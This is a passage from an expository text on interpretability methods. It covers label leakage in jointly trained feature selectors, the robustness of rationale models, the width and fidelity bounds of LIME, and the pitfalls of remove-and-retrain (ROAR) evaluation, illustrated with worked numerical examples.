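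In an invented example, a model has to tell handwritten 3s from 8s in 1,000 images, 500 of each. The selector shows the predictor only the top-left pixel when it classifies an image as an 8, and only the bottom-right pixel when it classifies it as a 3. Both corners are blank in every image, so their content can't distinguish the digits. But the predictor can learn that top-left means 8 and bottom-right means 3. If the selector classifies 980 of the images correctly, the predictor is right about the same 980.

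Compare this with a selection that a person would accept, say 30 pixels on the left side of the digit, where an 8 is closed and a 3 is open. Suppose the predictor is also right about 980 images with these pixels. With the error rate as the prediction loss, the two costs are

30 informative pixels: 0.02 + 30λ

1 corner pixel: 0.02 + λ

Selecting the corner pixel gives a lower loss at any penalty above zero, and the difference of 29λ grows with the penalty. An engineer who raises the penalty to get a clearer explanation therefore also makes training favour the code more strongly. The selector could reduce the loss further by showing no pixels for a 3 and one corner pixel for an 8.

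Jethani and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the features determine the label without noise, and there are no more classes than features, the best solution to the joint objective selects at most one feature per example. They also found the effect in practice with L2X, an existing method that trains selector and predictor together. L2X classified images of the ten digits with 96.0 percent accuracy from one selected pixel per image, compared with 97.8 percent for a model that used all 784 pixels.

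*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) formally defines a selector as free of label leakage if conditioning on its selection does not change the distribution of the label. In the example, an image is an 8 with probability one half. Learning that the selector chose the top-left corner raises that probability to about 98 percent, so the selector leaks the label.

The leak can be worse if the explanation method has access to the true label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) shows that such a method can give low scores to every feature that counts against that label. The remaining features may then predict the label better than the full input, which is a sign that the explanation contains information the model never had.

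A selection can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain who are tested for troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. Heart imaging helps to predict whether a patient will die if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. A selector can use the troponin value to choose between the two images and pass only the chosen one to the predictor. The type of image then indicates whether troponin was abnormal, so the predictor loses no accuracy, but a doctor who reads the explanation finds no mention of troponin.

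### Training the predictor on random selections

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues built an evaluator called EVAL-X. They hide each pixel of each training image with probability one half and train the evaluator to predict the digit from the rest. Because the hiding is random, the positions of the visible pixels carry no information about the digit. They then run the evaluator on the pixels selected by the model under test. In the invented example, a visible corner is equally common among 3s and 8s, so the evaluator does no better than chance and is right about 500 of the 1,000 images. Training the evaluator on the selected pixels instead would not work, because it would learn the code.

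Their explanation method, REAL-X, applies the same idea during training. It trains the predictor only on random selections and trains the selector to do well with that predictor. The predictor never adapts to the selector's habits, so a code brings no benefit. For comparison, they also built BASE-X, which uses nearly the same training procedure but lets the two parts adapt to each other. INVASE is another published method that trains them jointly. The results for the ten digits were as follows:

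| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |

L2X gives the shortest explanation and the highest accuracy by the usual measure, but its accuracy under EVAL-X is little better than guessing among ten digits. The comparison between REAL-X and BASE-X is the most informative because it shows how much the results depend on training the predictor separately.

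However, EVAL-X favours REAL-X, because REAL-X trains its selector against a predictor built in the same way as the evaluator. The evaluator is also trained on images with pixels hidden by coin flips, which leave about 392 of the 784 pixels visible and almost never fewer than 330, so a selection of a few pixels is out-of-distribution for it. This matters little for L2X, because no single pixel could identify ten digits with 96 percent accuracy. For INVASE and BASE-X, it may explain some of the drop.

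Better independent evidence comes from a set of chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart and the rest a normal one. L2X reached 75.0 percent accuracy with its own predictor but 54.0 percent under EVAL-X. Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29.

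Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) point out in *Hide&Seek* that REAL-X's predictor has a difficult task because it must handle any subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. *Hide&Seek* returns to training the selector and predictor together, but changes what the predictor receives in place of a hidden feature. Many earlier methods insert a fixed value such as zero, which can itself come to encode information. Suppose a café's profit depends on iced drinks on warm days and hot chocolate on cold ones. If the selector hides the temperature on all warm days, the predictor can learn that zero means warm. The explanation then omits the temperature on those days, although it matters every day. *Hide&Seek* instead inserts a value drawn at random from the data, so the predictor cannot easily detect that a feature is hidden.

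Ellinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which one feature determines which others matter. That feature was below zero in half of the examples and above zero in the rest, so by their theory a model that uses a code could leave it out of its selection half the time. INVASE identified the feature as important in about 51 percent of examples and L2X in about 58 percent, while REAL-X and Hide&Seek identified it in all of them.

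The remedy is less convincing on realistic features. Ellinson and colleagues gave the records of 30,000 credit card holders artificial labels, so that they knew which features mattered. When the relevance of other features depended on age, Hide&Seek found between 87 and 96 percent of the relevant features, more than INVASE or REAL-X, but about a third of its selections were irrelevant. On one task where no feature played this role, INVASE selected exactly the relevant features, while Hide&Seek found only 67 percent of them. The two methods predicted actual defaults almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.770, so predictive accuracy gives little indication of which method explains better.

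Liu and colleagues found that a selector can create a false link to the label even when the data contain none. They trained a selector with the sole objective of keeping 10 percent of each beer review, so its choices were effectively random, and then trained a predictor on these snippets. The predictor reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58 percent on the same snippets, which suggests that the snippets contained little information about the beer's aroma, though the low score may also reflect that this predictor wasn't trained on snippets.

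The first predictor did much worse on validation reviews, so it had probably memorised chance patterns in its training snippets. In joint training, such mistakes can reinforce themselves, because the selector learns to supply whatever the predictor relies on. Liu and colleagues show an example, which they admit they picked for effect. The selector chose only a full stop from a favourable review of a beer's appearance, and the predictor treated it as a sign of a positive review.

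Their remedy adds a third network, an attacker, which searches each review for a piece of text that makes the predictor give the wrong answer. It might pick a full stop from an unfavourable review, for example. Training then teaches the predictor to give each answer a probability of one half on such pieces. The attacker succeeded very often against the standard model but only about half the time after this training. The selected words also matched human choices better in all nine beer settings. Some of the attacker's early successes may not show a fault in the standard model, since a mixed review contains real praise as well as real criticism.

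### Selected words in a new domain

Even a selector that leaks nothing has learned which words to pick using data from only one source. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested how well such models work on data from other sources. They trained models on each of six collections of reviews, covering films, businesses and three kinds of Amazon product, and tested them on two of the other collections, which gave twelve training and test pairs.

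One of their models, HardKuma, trains selector and predictor together. In nine of the twelve pairs, its score did not differ significantly from that of a similar network with the full text. But they trained each model only five times, so the test could miss sizeable gaps. They describe the two models as comparable when trained on long film reviews and tested on business reviews from Yelp, for example, although HardKuma scored 47.2 and the full-text model 41.0. (These are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and have a maximum of 100.)

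Within the training domain, the full-text models had a mean F1 of 78.0 and HardKuma had 75.4. In the new domains, the means were 63.0 and 60.8. Selecting words therefore lowered mean F1 by two to three points in both settings, and both types of model scored about 15 points lower in the new domains. As with the courts' point tables, using fewer features made little difference to this drop.

Some results were much worse than the average. HardKuma, trained on Yelp and tested on long film reviews, scored 73.3, while the full-text model scored 84.5. Chrysostomou and Aletras suspect that HardKuma had learned words specific to Yelp from that very large dataset. The training domain also affected the length of the explanations. On short film reviews, a model trained on such reviews selected 57 percent of the words, but one trained on Yelp selected only 14 percent. The shorter rationales reflect only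 where the model was trained, though a reader might take them as a sign that the reviews were simple.

Another model, FRESH, scores the words with a feature attribution method, then trains a separate predictor on the highest-scoring words. Its best versions matched the full-text model in five of the twelve pairs, and the results depended heavily on the scoring method. After training on short film reviews, FRESH scored 81.8 on long ones with one form of attention and 52.6 with another.

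Chrysostomou and Aletras also examined explanations computed after training, for which the usual measures of faithfulness were misleading. One of them, sufficiency, is high when the model remains confident in its prediction with only the top-scoring words. For a model trained on Yelp, the best method's sufficiency rose from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on short film reviews, but the sufficiency of randomly chosen words also rose, from 0.23 to 0.41. The method's lead over random words shrank from 0.09 to 0.04, even though its higher score suggested more faithful explanations. They therefore recommend comparing every such score with a random baseline.

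### Whether selection protects against added text

A selector might be more useful if the new data contain irrelevant material that it can leave out. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this by inserting a sentence into each test example without changing the correct answer. To a favourable beer review, for instance, they added "The tea looks horrible." They compared a full-text model with two that select first, VIB and SPECTRA, on five tasks. FEVER asks whether a passage supports a claim, and MultiRC and SQuAD ask questions about a passage. The other two tasks are to judge a beer's appearance and a hotel's cleanliness. The table gives each model's score before and after the insertion:

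| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the size of the drops, which were smaller for the selecting models on every task except the hotel reviews. The scores after the insertion are less favourable to selection. On SQuAD, the full-text model still scored highest because it had started so far ahead. On MultiRC, all three models ended within a point of each other. Selection gave a clear benefit only on the beer reviews and, with VIB, on FEVER.

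Chen and colleagues inserted sentences such as "My car is dirty" into the hotel reviews. VIB selected the inserted adjective 98.5 percent of the time when it was "dirty" or "clean", but half the time when it was "old" or "new". The selector had learned to pick words about cleanliness regardless of what they described. The predictor then received the misleading word with little other text to outweigh it, which may be why the selecting models' performance fell more than the full-text model's. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the inserted sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

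The two 2022 studies reach different conclusions about selection because they change the data in different ways. Chen and colleagues add a distraction but leave the original evidence in place, so a selector trained to pick out that evidence can still do so. Chrysostomou and Aletras test models in a new domain, where the useful words change. In one of their examples, an instrument review reads "Work great and sound good". A model trained on grocery reviews, where few products make a sound, mostly highlighted "Work great", while models trained on reviews of music products gave more weight to "sound good".

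Training the selector on the words people consider important made the models less robust in Chen and colleagues' tests. VIB's loss on FEVER grew from 5.2 to 8.8 points, and on MultiRC the share of inserted sentences that it selected rose from 36 to 59 percent. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) similarly reports that attacks changed the rationales themselves more easily after training on human choices.

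Chen and colleagues got better results with a simpler addition to the training data. They inserted random Wikipedia sentences into the training passages and trained the selector to leave them out. VIB then lost 0.6 points on FEVER instead of 5.2, even though the sentences added at test time closely resembled the claims and the Wikipedia sentences did not. But this training prepares a selector only for irrelevant additions, and it does not teach a model trained on groceries to select the word "sound".

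## Local linear explanations and how far they reach

A model can select words from its input before it predicts only if engineers build it to do so. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, a method that explains single predictions of any finished model without looking inside it. LIME explains each prediction with a simpler model that only has to match the original near one input.

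To explain a prediction about a text, LIME makes altered copies by deleting random words and runs the model on each copy. It weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original text and σ is the width of the neighbourhood, so close copies count most. It then picks the few words that best account for the model's outputs and fits a linear model that predicts those outputs from the chosen words. Each word's coefficient in the linear model is its score in the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

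Suppose an invented film review consists of the words "not bad", and all four possible copies count equally. The best-fitting linear model is 0.275, plus 0.25 if "not" is present, plus 0.15 if "bad" is present:

| Words kept | Model's probability that the review is favourable | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| not | 0.30 | 0.525 |
| bad | 0.20 | 0.425 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.275 |

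The explanation counts both "not" and "bad" in the film's favour. This is reasonable for the full review, because deleting either word lowers the model's probability. But without "not", adding "bad" lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.20, while the linear model's output rises. A linear model gives each word the same effect whatever the other words are, so it cannot match all four rows. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that when a model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest telling the user how well the explanation fits the altered copies.

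Even so, a local explanation can reveal a fault that testing on held-out data misses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The explanation covered only the classifier's behaviour near one post, and a person had to infer that a classifier relying on such words would probably fail on texts from elsewhere.

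### How the width changes the explanation

Take a model with one feature, f(x) = x², and explain its output at x = 3 by the tangent, the line 6x − 9 that touches the curve there. At a distance of 0.1, where x = 3.1, the model gives 9.61 and the line gives 9.60, an error of 0.01. At a distance of 1, where x = 4, they give 16 and 15, an error of 1. For any distance h, the error is

(3 + h)² − (9 + 6h) = h²

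so going ten times as far makes the error a hundred times as large.

LIME fits its line to the whole neighbourhood, so the width can also change the explanation. Suppose f(x) = x³ and the line is fitted to points drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation s. The best line has a slope of 3 + 3s². With s = 0.1 the slope is 3.03, close to the tangent's slope of 3 at x = 1, but with s = 1 it is 6. A user who sees only the slope cannot tell which width produced it. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice of width as still under discussion, and as difficult or impossible to get right when the shape of the model's decision surface is unclear.

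### Testing explanations at real inputs

These examples favour narrow neighbourhoods, but those contain few real data points. LIME avoids this problem by making as many altered copies of the input as it needs. Other methods, such as MAPLE and RL-LIM, fit every explanation to the same set of real data points and give more weight to those near the input. With few data points nearby, such an explanation can overfit. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) examines when such explanations hold on new data points.

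The usual measure, neighbourhood fidelity (NF), takes a real input x, builds the explanation there and tests it at an altered point x′ nearby. Li and colleagues swap the two roles. Their mirrored neighbourhood fidelity (MNF) builds the explanation at the altered point x′ and tests it at the real input x:

NF = average of (f(x′) − g_x(x′))²

MNF = average of (f(x) − g_x′(x))²

Here f is the model and g_x is the explanation built at x. Both quantities are errors, so lower is better despite the word "fidelity". For f(x) = x² with tangents as explanations, each squared error is h⁴. If the altered points follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the MNF is 3σ⁴, which is 0.0003 for σ = 0.1 and 3 for σ = 1.

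The swap matters when the altered points are unrealistic. Li and colleagues give the example of a model f = x₁ − βx₁x₂² and data in which x₂ is always zero, so the model outputs x₁ on every real input. Suppose β = 3 and we explain the model at x₁ = x₂ = 0, using altered points whose features each have standard deviation 1. The average of x₂² over these points is 1, so the linear explanation with the lowest NF is (1 − 3)x₁ = −2x₁, which has the wrong sign for every real input. An explanation fitted to real inputs is x₁, which matches the model exactly on those inputs.

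Testing at real inputs, however, cannot show which of two identical features the model uses. Suppose the data also contain a feature x₃ that always equals x₁. Then x₁, x₃ and −x₁ + 2x₃ all have an MNF of zero, although the model ignores x₃. The bank analyst could not separate jobs from wage accounts for the same reason. Testing at altered points would show that x₃ has no effect. NF therefore suits a user who wants to know which features the model depends on, while MNF suits one who wants to predict its outputs on realistic cases.

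### A bound on explanations and a bound on the model

Both of Li and colleagues' bounds depend on how much the neighbourhoods of the training examples overlap. They measure this with a disjointedness factor, ρ:

ρ = ∫ √( (1/m) Σ pᵢ(x′)² ) dx′

where m is the number of examples and pᵢ is the probability density of the neighbourhood around example i. The factor is 1 when all the neighbourhoods coincide and √m when none of them overlap. In a simplified case, where every neighbourhood is uniform and covers a fraction q of the data, ρ = 1/√q.

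The bound on explanations holds with high probability:

MNF on new points ≤ MNF on the fitted points + C · ρ · R · ln m

C is a constant, and R is the Rademacher complexity of the simple models used as explanations, a measure of how well they can fit random labels. R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. In the simplified case, ρR therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√(qm), where qm is the number of examples in each neighbourhood. A larger dataset reduces ρR only if it puts more examples near each input.

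Linear explanations that fit over wide neighbourhoods are more likely to hold on new points. With 20 features, a linear explanation has 21 adjustable numbers, one weight per feature and a constant. If its neighbourhood contains 20 examples, it can almost always match the model's outputs on all of them exactly, whatever those outputs are, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will hold on the next example. If the neighbourhood contains 2,000 examples and the explanation still fits closely, the model is probably close to linear there.

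The cost is the error that grows with distance. Suppose 1,000 examples are evenly spaced between 0 and 10, and tangents explain f(x) = x²:

| Neighbourhood extends to a distance of | Examples inside | 1/√(examples inside) | Largest error of the tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.07 | 1 |

The other bound concerns the model's own mean squared error on new examples:

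test error ≤ 4 × training error + 2 × MNF on new points + 4 × MNF on training points + C′ · ρ · R · ln m

If simple explanations match a model closely over wide neighbourhoods, a few simple pieces can approximate the model, and they cannot fit many chance patterns in the training data. The bound gives no useful guarantee for a model that linear explanations match only in tiny neighbourhoods. It extends the argument about small sets of readable models to black boxes that behave simply. But even when the explanations are perfect, the bound allows a test error of four times the training error, so it is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for certifying a particular model.

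### Experiments with neighbourhood width

Li and colleagues tested these ideas with neural networks on five tabular datasets. They fitted linear explanations to half of the examples held out from training, then measured the MNF on the other half. As they widened the neighbourhoods, the error on the fitted half rose steadily. On the other half it fell over some range of widths, and on most of the datasets the gap between the halves narrowed, as the bound predicts. On two datasets the error on the other half rose at first, then dropped and levelled off. They suspect that a single linear model approximates each of these two networks well everywhere, so very wide neighbourhoods add little error.

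If ρ grew as fast as √m, the last term of each bound would never shrink. In *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, an article for a wider audience, Nagarajan and Li (2021) report that ρ grew roughly as m^0.2 for widths around one standard deviation of a feature, and that the error on the fitted examples was still acceptable. If we ignore the logarithm, the last term then shrinks as m^−0.3, so ten times as much data halves it. However, the experiments chose each explanation to minimise MNF directly, which neither LIME nor MAPLE does, so the results support the bound more than they support the methods in common use.

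### Single explanations and many features

The bound applies to an average over explanations, so a few can still be badly wrong. Li and colleagues add that in sparse regions of the data, such as rare diseases, an explanation fitted to real examples may mostly reflect how the model treats more common cases. The bound also assumes that the analyst has fixed the model and the neighbourhoods using separate data. If she tries several neighbourhood widths on the same examples and keeps the best-looking one, the guarantee no longer holds as stated.

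With many features, practical neighbourhoods hardly overlap and the bound becomes trivial. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. If a linear explanation covers a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either it is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data. That limit is one ninth with three features and less than a billionth with 20.

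An auditor who sees only decisions and explanations needs other cases inside the ball to check the explanation. With 20 features, she might need more than a billion cases to find another inside it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose the spheres to be hard for linear models, but they expect similar trouble with photographs, where a map of the important pixels in one image is of little use for any other. They conclude that auditors need more access to the model.

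Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. Specifically, the models consistent with both the prediction and the explanation must have a lower Rademacher complexity than the models consistent with the prediction alone. They prove that the slope at a single point is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. For example, x² + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from x² by more than 0.001, but near x = 3 its slope ranges from about −4 to 16.

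LIME with a width of 0.1 would average out this ripple, so the proof applies less directly to LIME than to raw slopes. In Günther and colleagues' analysis, a slope becomes informative if the developer also discloses that the model's slopes and curvature are small. The developer can also vouch that the explanation holds throughout a stated neighbourhood. Either way, the user needs to know how far the explanation reaches.

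### Repeated runs and new sources

Much recent work on LIME concerns a different fault, which is that two runs on the same input can give different explanations because the altered copies are random. *Green LIME* names this as the most frequent criticism of the method. A case study in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times for each example to get consistent results. Repetition reduces the random variation but not the effect of the width. For f(x) = x³ at x = 1 with s = 1, the average of 20 runs would be close to 6, although the slope at that point is 3.

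Stability scores also depend on the threshold the analyst chooses. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) treats the order of two features as stable only if the distributions of their scores are far enough apart, so a lower threshold gives the same explanations higher stability scores.

Some recent tests of fidelity also rely on artificial points. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) scores each explanation on 50,000 synthetic points within a set radius. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticises LIME's usual sampling for ignoring dependencies between features, as in the example where x₂ is always zero. *ExplainReduce* (2025) comes closer to Li and colleagues' question by testing each local model on the nearest real neighbours of its input.

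Li and colleagues' bounds do not cover distribution shift, because they require new points to come from the same source as the fitted ones. In their example with β = 3, the explanation x₁ is perfect as long as x₂ stays at zero, but the original data give no indication of what value x₂ will take in a new source. If x₂ is always 1, the model computes x₁ − 3x₁ = −2x₁. The explanation x₁ then has the wrong sign everywhere, and −2x₁, which was wrong for every original input, is exactly right. If x₂ is always 2, the model computes −11x₁, and neither explanation is close.

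Lakkaraju and colleagues measured losses of fidelity in new populations, but there is little other direct evidence on how well LIME's explanations hold up under such shifts. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites Rahnama and Boström's finding that LIME is not robust to changes in the data distribution.

Galinkin also describes an experiment by Arora and colleagues in which people edited hotel reviews to make BERT, a Transformer, less confident in its predictions. LIME's explanations of individual reviews did not help them do this. People who saw the weights of a single linear model trained on BERT's predictions were significantly better at changing its answers.

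## Testing explanations by removing features and retraining

LIME scores words or patches of an image, and many other feature attribution methods score single pixels. Researchers cannot check these scores directly, because nobody knows which features a large network relies on. Instead, they often use a deletion test, removing the highest-scoring features and measuring how quickly the model's accuracy falls. If the scores are right, it should fall quickly.

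However, a photograph with thousands of greyed-out pixels is out-of-distribution for the model. Its accuracy may fall because the image looks strange, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore proposed retraining the model on the altered images. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

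1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Rank the pixels of each image by their scores.
3. Replace the top fraction of pixels with a fixed average colour, in both the training and the test images.
4. Train a new model of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method.

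Hooker and colleagues removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels, trained five models each time and compared every method with a random ranking.

The random ranking also shows why retraining is needed. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, the image network ResNet-50 was right 76.68 percent of the time. With a random 90 percent of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A ResNet-50 retrained on such images reached 63.53 percent. So about 63 of the 76 points lost without retraining were due to the unfamiliar look of the images, and only 13 to missing information.

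### Which methods beat a random ranking

The simplest method that Hooker and colleagues tested, the gradient, scores a pixel by how much a tiny change in it would change the model's output. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, then multiplies that average by the pixel's difference from black. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares these scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

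With 90 percent of ImageNet pixels removed, the retrained models had the following accuracy:

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Edge detector that ignores the model | 65.9% |
| Random | 63.5% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using the gradient | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, using the gradient | 10.4% |

The three basic methods did worse than a random ranking, and ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the random ranking on ImageNet and on two smaller datasets, of food and birds, whichever basic method they were applied to. Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods did worse than random at every fraction removed, but in their figures Guided Backprop was slightly ahead of random on all three datasets when they removed only 10 percent of the pixels.

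### What the model uses and what the data contain

The drawback of retraining is that the model in step 5 is not the model that the attribution explains. The new model can learn to use features that the original model ignored. Its accuracy therefore depends on how much information about the label remains in the altered data, whether or not the original model used that information.

The invented bank shows the difference. In its first town, steady jobs and wage accounts always go together, and the model uses only the account. We assume that half of the applicants have both and repay their loans, while the other half have neither and do not repay. We add a third feature, unrelated to repayment, which is whether the applicant prefers letters or email. We then remove the two features that an explanation ranks highest, setting each to the same value for everyone ("no" for the account). If two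 features tie at a score of zero, we remove the contact preference first.

| Explanation | Features removed | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the account matters (true) | Account, contact | 50% | 100% |
| Only the job matters (false) | Job, contact | 100% | 100% |
| Account and job matter equally (false) | Account, job | 50% | 50% |

After retraining, the true explanation scores no better than the first false one and worse than the second, because the new model uses whichever copy of the feature remains. Deletion without retraining does distinguish the first two rows. It tests the original model on out-of-distribution applicants, who have a job and no account, and the model's predictions for them show which feature it uses. Retraining removes the distribution shift and therefore this evidence.

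Hooker and colleagues defend the test by arguing that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy does not fall, either those pixels were uninformative to the model or other pixels contain the same information. They expect to recognise this redundancy by removing more and more pixels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

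The third row of the table is a counterexample to the first part of this defence, because accuracy falls even though the model never used the job feature. A sharp drop shows that a group of features together contained the information, but not which of them the model used.

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features. Four of these contained a signal z that determined the label, and all 16 contained a much larger shared noise term η. They took the worst possible ranking to be one that put the 12 features without the signal first. Without retraining, removing those 12 soon ruined a linear model's accuracy, so the bad ranking looked good. Accuracy held up with retraining until signal features were removed too.

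They count this as a success for ROAR, but using the other 12 features can improve a linear model's predictions. In a version with two features, x₁ = z/10 + η and x₂ = η, the difference x₁ − x₂ gives the signal exactly, although x₂ alone has no connection with the label. If we replace x₂ with its average, zero, the model is left with noise ten times as large as the signal. The fall without retraining therefore at least partly reflected the original model's real dependence on those features to cancel the noise. ROAR correctly identified where the signal was in the data, but that is different from identifying which features the model used.

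With real data, an analyst often cannot tell whether a poor test result comes from a poor explanation or from redundant features. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, applied ROAR to tabular data on Bangalore house prices and electron collisions. As they removed more features, the error rose in nearly a straight line, so removing the features ranked most important raised it about as much as removing the others. They suggest that either the attributions were poor or combinations of the remaining features could replace most of those removed.

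### Recomputing the explanation after each removal

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and tried to solve the redundancy problem. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a model relies on "great", a faithful explanation may rank only that word highly. But a model retrained without "great" can use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high and the explanation looks unfaithful.

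Recursive ROAR masks 10 percent of the words, retrains the model and computes new attributions before masking the next 10 percent. Once "great" is masked, for example, the retrained model has to use "liked", so a faithful method ranks "liked" highly and the test masks it next. Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal on the artificial data from Hooker and colleagues, with a linear model's weights as the attribution, while ordinary ROAR did not.

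At the bank, the procedure first removes the account. The retrained model uses the job, a faithful method identifies it, and accuracy falls to 50 percent when the job is removed too. The faithful method now gets the best possible score. However, a method that ignored the model and ranked features by their correlation with repayment would also remove both features and get the same score. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test evaluates an attribution method for a type of model, but not explanations of one particular trained model. The bank's manager would therefore still not know whether to believe the explanation of the bank's model.

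They tested four attribution methods on eight text tasks, using an LSTM, an older type of network, and RoBERTa, a Transformer. They scored each result as the area between the method's curve and the random curve, as a percentage of the largest area possible. A score of zero means the method did no better than random. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients scored −14 with the LSTM and 57 with RoBERTa. On the hardest of three artificial question-answering tasks, it scored 26 with the LSTM and −28 with RoBERTa, though the RoBERTa score is very uncertain. No method was best in every case. With RoBERTa, the plain gradient did better than a random ranking on all eight tasks, although it had done worse than one on photographs.

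### When the remaining features give away the label

Madsen and colleagues noticed that performance sometimes rose when they masked more words, which should be impossible if masking only removes information. They trace this to computing attributions for the correct label. The word "bad" is evidence for an unfavourable review, so the test masks it in unfavourable reviews and leaves it in favourable ones, such as those that call a film "not bad". In the altered data, "bad" then indicates a favourable review. The choice of features reveals the label, as it does with jointly trained selectors. The same thing may have happened in Hooker and colleagues' bird photographs, where accuracy under Guided Backprop rose from 55.5 percent with half the pixels removed to 59.8 percent with 90 percent removed.

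Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that this leak distorts ROAR whenever attributions can be negative. A feature gets a negative score if it counts as evidence for a different class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so it removes features with large negative scores last.

Suppose that handwritten 1s and 7s both contain a long stroke. Before removal, the stroke alone does not show whether a digit is a 1 or a 7. In a 1, the stroke supports the correct label, so it gets a positive score and its pixels are among the first that ROAR removes. In a 7, the stroke is evidence for a 1, so it gets a negative score and stays. After removal, a long stroke means that the digit is a 7. Cai and colleagues show a 7 that looks like a 1 after ROAR has removed 90 percent of its pixels.

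Even a feature that supports the correct class can get a negative score. Suppose the correct class is "cat", and a feature adds 1 to the network's raw score for "cat" and 2 to its raw score for "dog". If the two raw scores were equal before, the probability of "cat" falls from 50 to 27 percent, because the network converts raw scores into probabilities that sum to one.

The leak explains part of what Hooker and colleagues found. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad never give negative scores, so they also remove strong evidence for other classes. Madsen and colleagues likewise used only the size of the gradient, which may be why the gradient did better on text. But when Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the basic methods without averaging noisy copies, those methods only slightly outperformed random. Ignoring the sign therefore cannot by itself explain why accuracy fell to about 11 percent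 with SmoothGrad-Squared.

### The shape of the removed area

Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measure the effect of this difference with two rankings that don't depend on any model: one removes random single pixels, and the other removes a random rectangle. On bird photographs with half of the area removed, accuracy after retraining was 71.0 percent for single pixels and 28.2 percent for rectangles. With 90 percent removed, it was 62.0 and 5.3 percent. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so scattered removal leaves near-copies of the removed pixels behind, while a rectangle removes those too.

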